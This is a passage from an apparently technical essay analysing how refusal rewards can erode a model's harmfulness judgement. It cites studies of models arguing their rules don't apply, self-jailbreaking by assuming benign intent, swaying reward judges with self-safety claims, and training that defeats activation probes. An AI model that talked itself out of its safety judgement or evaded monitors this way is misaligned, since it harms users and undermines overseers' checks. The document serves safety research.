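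To see why this protects the verdict, let *q*₀ be the probability of refusal after a harmless verdict. The total probability of refusal is *pq* + (1 − *p*)*q*₀, and its derivative with respect to *p* is *q* − *q*₀. This is positive if the model refuses more often after a harmful verdict than after a harmless one, so rewarding refusal on prompts labelled harmful raises *p*. Penalising refusal on benign prompts lowers *p* for the same reason. With *q* = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, the derivative on a harmful prompt is 0.8. The consistency reward from the previous example has a derivative of −(1 − *q*), or −0.1, so it still lowers *p* even though the model nearly always acts on its verdict.

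The protection works only if the verdict changes how often the model refuses. If *q* and *q*₀ are equal, the model refuses equally often whatever it has written, so the reward does not favour accurate verdicts. Zhang and colleagues help prevent this by instructing the model to refuse if it considers the question unsafe. They report substantial improvements in safety in fewer than 200 training steps. If the assessment were excluded from the update, the reward could not improve it in this way, so developers who have labels should prefer to include it.

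If developers reward *answers* to harmful requests, the derivative with respect to *p* is −(*q* − *q*₀). The more closely a model's refusals depend on its verdict, the more strongly this reward lowers the probability of a harmful verdict.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether character training withstands a bad reward. They first trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution that includes a rule to avoid harm. They then rewarded harmful answers to a certain class of requests and did not grade the reasoning. Halfway through this second stage, the models with character training gave harmful answers to 60% of held-out requests of that class, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without it. By the end, the rates were about the same.

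The reasoning differed much more. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not cover the request. Without character training, the figure was 34%, and the model often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary technical problem. This fits the derivative, since a model that has learned to act on its rules gains more by deciding that they don't apply. But it doesn't prove the explanation, because Khursheed and colleagues measured the arguments in harmful replies, not *p*, *q* and *q*₀, and the reward favoured harm instead of consistency with a verdict.

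They also reminded the trained models of their constitution, either in the instructions or at the start of the reasoning, but refusals stayed far below their earlier level. A vacuously satisfied rule would produce this result, because a model that has concluded the rule doesn't apply can accept it in full and still answer.

For the same reason, an outside judge shouldn't rely on the verdict in the reply. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses a separate model to score responses for reinforcement learning, and instructs it to assess the content and ignore any claims the response makes about its own safety. Howe and Carroll found that such claims can influence a judge. As training went on, a small monitoring model that saw the reasoning along with the answer increasingly approved responses it had correctly rejected when it saw only the answer.

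### Models that talk themselves out of a correct judgement

Reasoning models can also come to describe harmful requests as benign without being trained on harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) examined models further trained on mathematics, code or similar problems. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's prompts, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. In 20% to 60% of the reasoning models' unsafe answers, the model had justified answering in its reasoning, for example by assuming a good purpose that the user had never mentioned.

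Yong and Bach compared the activations of one such model before and after 102 sentences of this kind. They extracted one direction for perceived harmfulness and another for willingness to comply. On average, such a sentence lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9 and raised the compliance score by 3.1. When they made the model write a sentence without an excuse at the same point, neither score changed much. Pushing the activations back towards harmfulness after the excuse made the model refuse more often.

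The fall in perceived harmfulness happened within a single reply. When Yong and Bach asked the same reasoning models directly whether each prompt was safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the prompts unsafe. A model's judgement when asked directly can therefore differ from the one it reaches while deciding how to respond. A filter based on a separate safety question would still work on these models, while one based on the end of the reasoning could fail.

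The ordinary problem-solving training mainly made the models more willing to comply. This isn't premise falsification, because there was no rule loss to lower. The result does show that the judgement nearest to the response can be the less reliable of the two, and a gate on refusal would naturally use that judgement. Adding 50 examples of careful safety reasoning to the training data brought refusals back above 95%. About 37% of the safe replies still contained an excuse, but the model no longer acted on it.

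### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on *h*(1 − *r*) with the gradient reaching *h*. The prediction that the judgement will fall before refusal rises is therefore based only on the formula and on evidence from other networks.

The closest work is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which trains a model against a probe that detects harmful completions from the model's own activations. One experiment used a version of Llama 3 without its usual refusals. When the probe stayed frozen, training shifted the activations until the average harmful completion was on the harmless side of the probe's boundary, and the probe stopped flagging harmful completions. The scores of benign completions fell too. Training a model with gradients through a detector can therefore defeat the detector while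 the text remains harmful.

When the experimenters kept updating the probe, or fitted a new one after every training step, they could still read the harmful signal. The probe's direction had turned by as much as 90 degrees, so an old copy would have been of little use. For a gated refusal loss, this suggests that the model might keep the information about harmfulness even if *h* collapses, and that developers could recover it with labels. But the loss in that experiment directly penalised the probe's score on the model's completions, whether or not the model refused, while a gated loss acts on the model's judgement of the request, and only to the extent that the model fails to refuse.

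On the other hand, harmfulness detectors mostly kept working in the fine-tuning studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Tsatsos. None of that training sent a gradient to the judgement, though, so the results make it less likely that drift alone would destroy a detached *h*, but they don't show that a live *h* would survive.

A direct test could borrow the protocol of *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which asks a model to rate a request's harm from 1 to 5 and predict whether it will refuse, then presents the same request in a fresh conversation and records what the model does. The test set has 300 requests on ten sensitive topics. The requests range from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each has two paraphrases. Researchers could train copies of one model with the refusal rule gated by labels, a frozen classifier, a live *h* or a detached *h*, and run the protocol before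 and after training. They should also record *h* itself, since the model's stated rating might stay accurate while the score that controls the rule collapses. The formula predicts that the live version will lose the most harmfulness score on the harmful requests that the model answered before training. If the detached version loses just as much, the cause is the shared layers rather than the premise update.
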